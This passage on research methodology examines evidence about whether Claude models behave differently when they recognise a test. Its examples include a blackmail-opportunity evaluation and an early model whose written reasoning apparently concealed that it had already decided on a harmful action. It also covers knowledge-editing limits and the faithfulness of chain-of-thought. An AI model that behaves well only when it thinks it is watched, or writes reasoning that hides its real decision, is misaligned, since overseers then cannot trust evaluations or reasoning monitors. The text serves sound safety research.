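Attempts to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested can also fail to remove it. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a test with an opportunity to commit blackmail, and used a second model to describe Opus 4.6's activations in words. Steering almost eliminated Opus 4.6's written mentions of a test, but the descriptions still often mentioned one. Misbehaviour stayed near zero, but this is only weak evidence that recognition doesn't matter, because much of the recognition remained.

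Even completely suppressing a model's awareness of being tested might not show how it behaves in real use. Anthropic offers two interpretations of the results for Opus 4.6. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in realistic settings than the tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. If so, it would also check in real use, and the steered model lacks a safeguard that the released model would have.

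Another way to build the null model is to change the training, which Anthropic partly tried with Opus 4.5. It left out material that it suspected of encouraging test recognition, including scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rates were similar by the end of training, so the change didn't produce a model without test recognition. The two models also differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the change.

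Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being graded changed how it communicated in coding tasks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a search through an early version's activations for unstated thoughts. The model seemed to recognise a test in some transcripts where it behaved well and in others where it misbehaved. These cases suggest that recognition doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but they don't measure how much it changes behaviour.

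The experiments support the claim that suppressing some test-related directions makes certain Claude models more willing to cooperate with misuse than suppressing unrelated directions does. They don't establish how much the models' recognition of a test contributes to this effect. Anthropic has stated that evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects". Because this statement is about the size of an effect, it depends on the references in a way that the weaker first claim doesn't.

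### Whether dangerous knowledge has a location

Researchers who want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model might first look for where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues did this with causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method described earlier.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found essentially no relation between the locations identified by tracing and the layers where edits worked. ROME and MEMIT, two methods for rewriting facts, succeeded when they edited layers 4 to 9, even though tracing often pointed to other layers. The result held across several localization methods, editing methods, models and data sets. Tracing uses noise as its reference, which is disputed, but that alone is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

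The mismatch is less surprising if the two experiments test different things. Tracing tests which activations can restore an answer, whereas editing tests which weights can change it. Suppose layer 16 adds 3 to the score for "Paris". Restoring layer 16's activations in a corrupted run would show where "Paris" comes from, but an edit at layer 5 that adds 5 to the score for "Rome" would make the model answer "Rome" without changing layer 16.

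The example also shows why a successful edit doesn't prove that the old answer was removed. The 3 points for "Paris" are still in the weights. If further training reduced the 5 points for "Rome" to 2, the model would answer "Paris" again. Similarly, an edit that only makes a model give harmless answers may leave dangerous knowledge in place.

A better test of removal is to fine-tune the edited model on a small amount of related material and see how much of the knowledge returns. The questions in the final test must not appear in that material, because otherwise the model could learn their answers from it. The reference is a model that never learned the subject and has had the same fine-tuning:

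knowledge remaining = (edited model − untaught model) / (original model − untaught model)

Suppose the original model answers 70% of questions correctly, and editing lowers this to 25%, the rate for guessing among four options. After the same fine-tuning, the original scores 70%, the edited model 65%, and a model that was never taught the knowledge 35%. Relative to the untaught model, the edited model retains 30 of the original's 35 points, or 86% of the knowledge. A test run only before fine-tuning would have suggested that the edit removed all of it.

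The untaught model takes the most compute because it requires a second training run without the subject. Using chance as the reference instead would give 40 of 45 points, or 89%, in this example. The difference would be larger if the fine-tuning material taught more of the subject or if the untaught model could work out many answers from general knowledge.

Causal tracing can show that certain layers restore a fact under a particular kind of corruption. This doesn't establish that those layers are the best place to edit, and a successful edit doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* still considers tracing a reasonable method that has given insight into how models store facts. If removing a located component has little effect, self-repair may be hiding its role.

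### Whether written reasoning produces the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read it for signs of bad intentions, which is most useful if the text actually shapes the answer. Researchers can test this by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Their options resemble those for ablating activations:

| Change to the reasoning | Closest equivalent | Possible bias |
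|---|---|---|
| Delete a step | Zero ablation | The model may work out the missing step again |
| Insert a different step | Inserting a value from another input | The new step may add false information |
| Let the model write the step again | Resampling | The model may rarely write a useful alternative |
| Allow no written reasoning | Restricted baseline | The model also loses computation |

Suppose a model is asked for 12 × 13 − 6, writes that 12 × 13 is 156, and then answers 150. If a researcher deletes the 156, the model may calculate it again and still answer 150, so the step looks unimportant. If the researcher changes 156 to 166, the model may answer 160, so the step looks decisive. The second test shows that the model reads the step, but part of the effect it measures comes from the false number.

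*Thought Anchors* (2025) uses resampling to avoid inserting steps the model didn't write. Across 100 continuations, it compares the final answers when the model writes a particular sentence with those when it writes one with a different meaning. The most influential sentences were typically those where the model made a plan or went back on an earlier step.

The number of continuations limits how small an effect this method can detect. If the model gives a certain answer about half the time, its rate over 100 continuations has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so a single sentence must shift the rate by roughly 14 points for its effect to stand out clearly. A small measured effect therefore doesn't show that a sentence is irrelevant.

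Resampling also lets the rest of the reasoning change. If the model skips a calculation in one sentence but does it two sentences later, the original sentence will seem to matter little. *Thought Anchors* therefore includes a second test, which suppresses attention to one sentence and measures the effect on the tokens of each later sentence. This keeps the text fixed and tests a more direct connection. It can still miss information that other sentences have repeated. Attention that would have gone to the blocked sentence also moves elsewhere, which may have its own effects.

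These tests show which steps matter within a given piece of reasoning. Asking for an immediate answer shows how well the model can do without written reasoning. If accuracy then falls from 90% to 50%, writing helps, but the difference could come from the content of the text or from the extra processing that each new token allows. That extra processing may be why padding helped in Wu and colleagues' multiplication task. A fairer baseline for content would let the model write the same number of meaningless tokens.

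Even that baseline may understate what a model could do without reasoning. Training a model to reason in writing puts little pressure on it to learn to answer immediately. Training a second model to answer immediately would show what a model can learn to do without written reasoning. As with other restricted models, the result would depend on whether the researcher matched the two models in size or in computation.

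High accuracy without reasoning doesn't show that a model ignores the reasoning it does write. The immediate answer and the reasoned one may come from different processes, just as backup heads can take over the work of the name movers that are normally active. If accuracy without reasoning is low, the model needs to write something, but it may not be writing its real reasons.

The search through Claude Mythos 5.1's activations found possible cases of that second problem. In some transcripts, an early version of the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but its activations, as described by another model, suggested that it had already decided to. Those descriptions may be wrong. If they are right, resampling the reasoning would usually lead to the same action. Inserting a strong argument against the action might still change the outcome, which would show that the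 text could influence the model but not that the original text did.

Feng and colleagues' estimate for written remarks about tests was 4–10%, with statistical intervals that included zero. This estimate is an average over all responses, including those without such a remark. If 10% of responses mention a test, and removing the remark lowers refusals in those responses by 20 percentage points, the overall refusal rate falls by only 2 points. A small share therefore doesn't rule out a large effect on the responses that mention a test.

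The evidence still supports the claim that some written steps influence some answers. None of the three methods in *Thought Anchors* compares a model with one that cannot write any reasoning, so they don't show how much of the model's ability depends on the text. A developer who relies on reading the reasoning needs a stronger claim, that every important influence on the answer appears in the text. Changing the text can't establish this, because it leaves any unwritten influences in place.

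### Some effect, a particular size or no effect

Each of these claims has a weaker and a stronger version, and the versions need different evidence:

| Subject | There is some effect | The effect has a certain size | The remaining effect is negligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | The model uses information in them | They account for most of its performance | What they miss doesn't matter |
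| Test recognition | It changes some behaviour | It explains most good behaviour in tests | The model would behave as well without it |
| Stored knowledge | Editing a layer changes an answer | The layer holds most of the knowledge | No usable knowledge remains after the edit |
| Written reasoning | A step changes some answers | The text determines most answers | Nothing outside the text matters |

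One convincing comparison is enough to support a claim in the first column. The cautious choice is a strict control, such as a direction that disrupts the model at least as much as the target does. If the target still has a larger effect, other reasonable null models may change the estimate without overturning the claim.

A claim about how much a mechanism matters needs a reference that matches the claim's wording. "Most of the model's performance" has no fixed meaning until someone states what counts as no performance, which is why the same SAE can be given figures of both 98.2% and 10%.

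The cautious choice is often the opposite one when the claim is that an effect is negligible. Subtracting a control makes an effect smaller, which lowers the risk of finding a false effect but raises the risk of missing a real one. Researchers who want to show that test recognition doesn't matter should therefore also report the change before subtraction, and check that the intervention removed the recognition. Likewise, researchers who claim to have removed knowledge should try hard to recover it.

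The number of trials matters too. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so 100 trials without misbehavior are compatible with a rate of 3%. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 such trials, and the trials would have to resemble real use.
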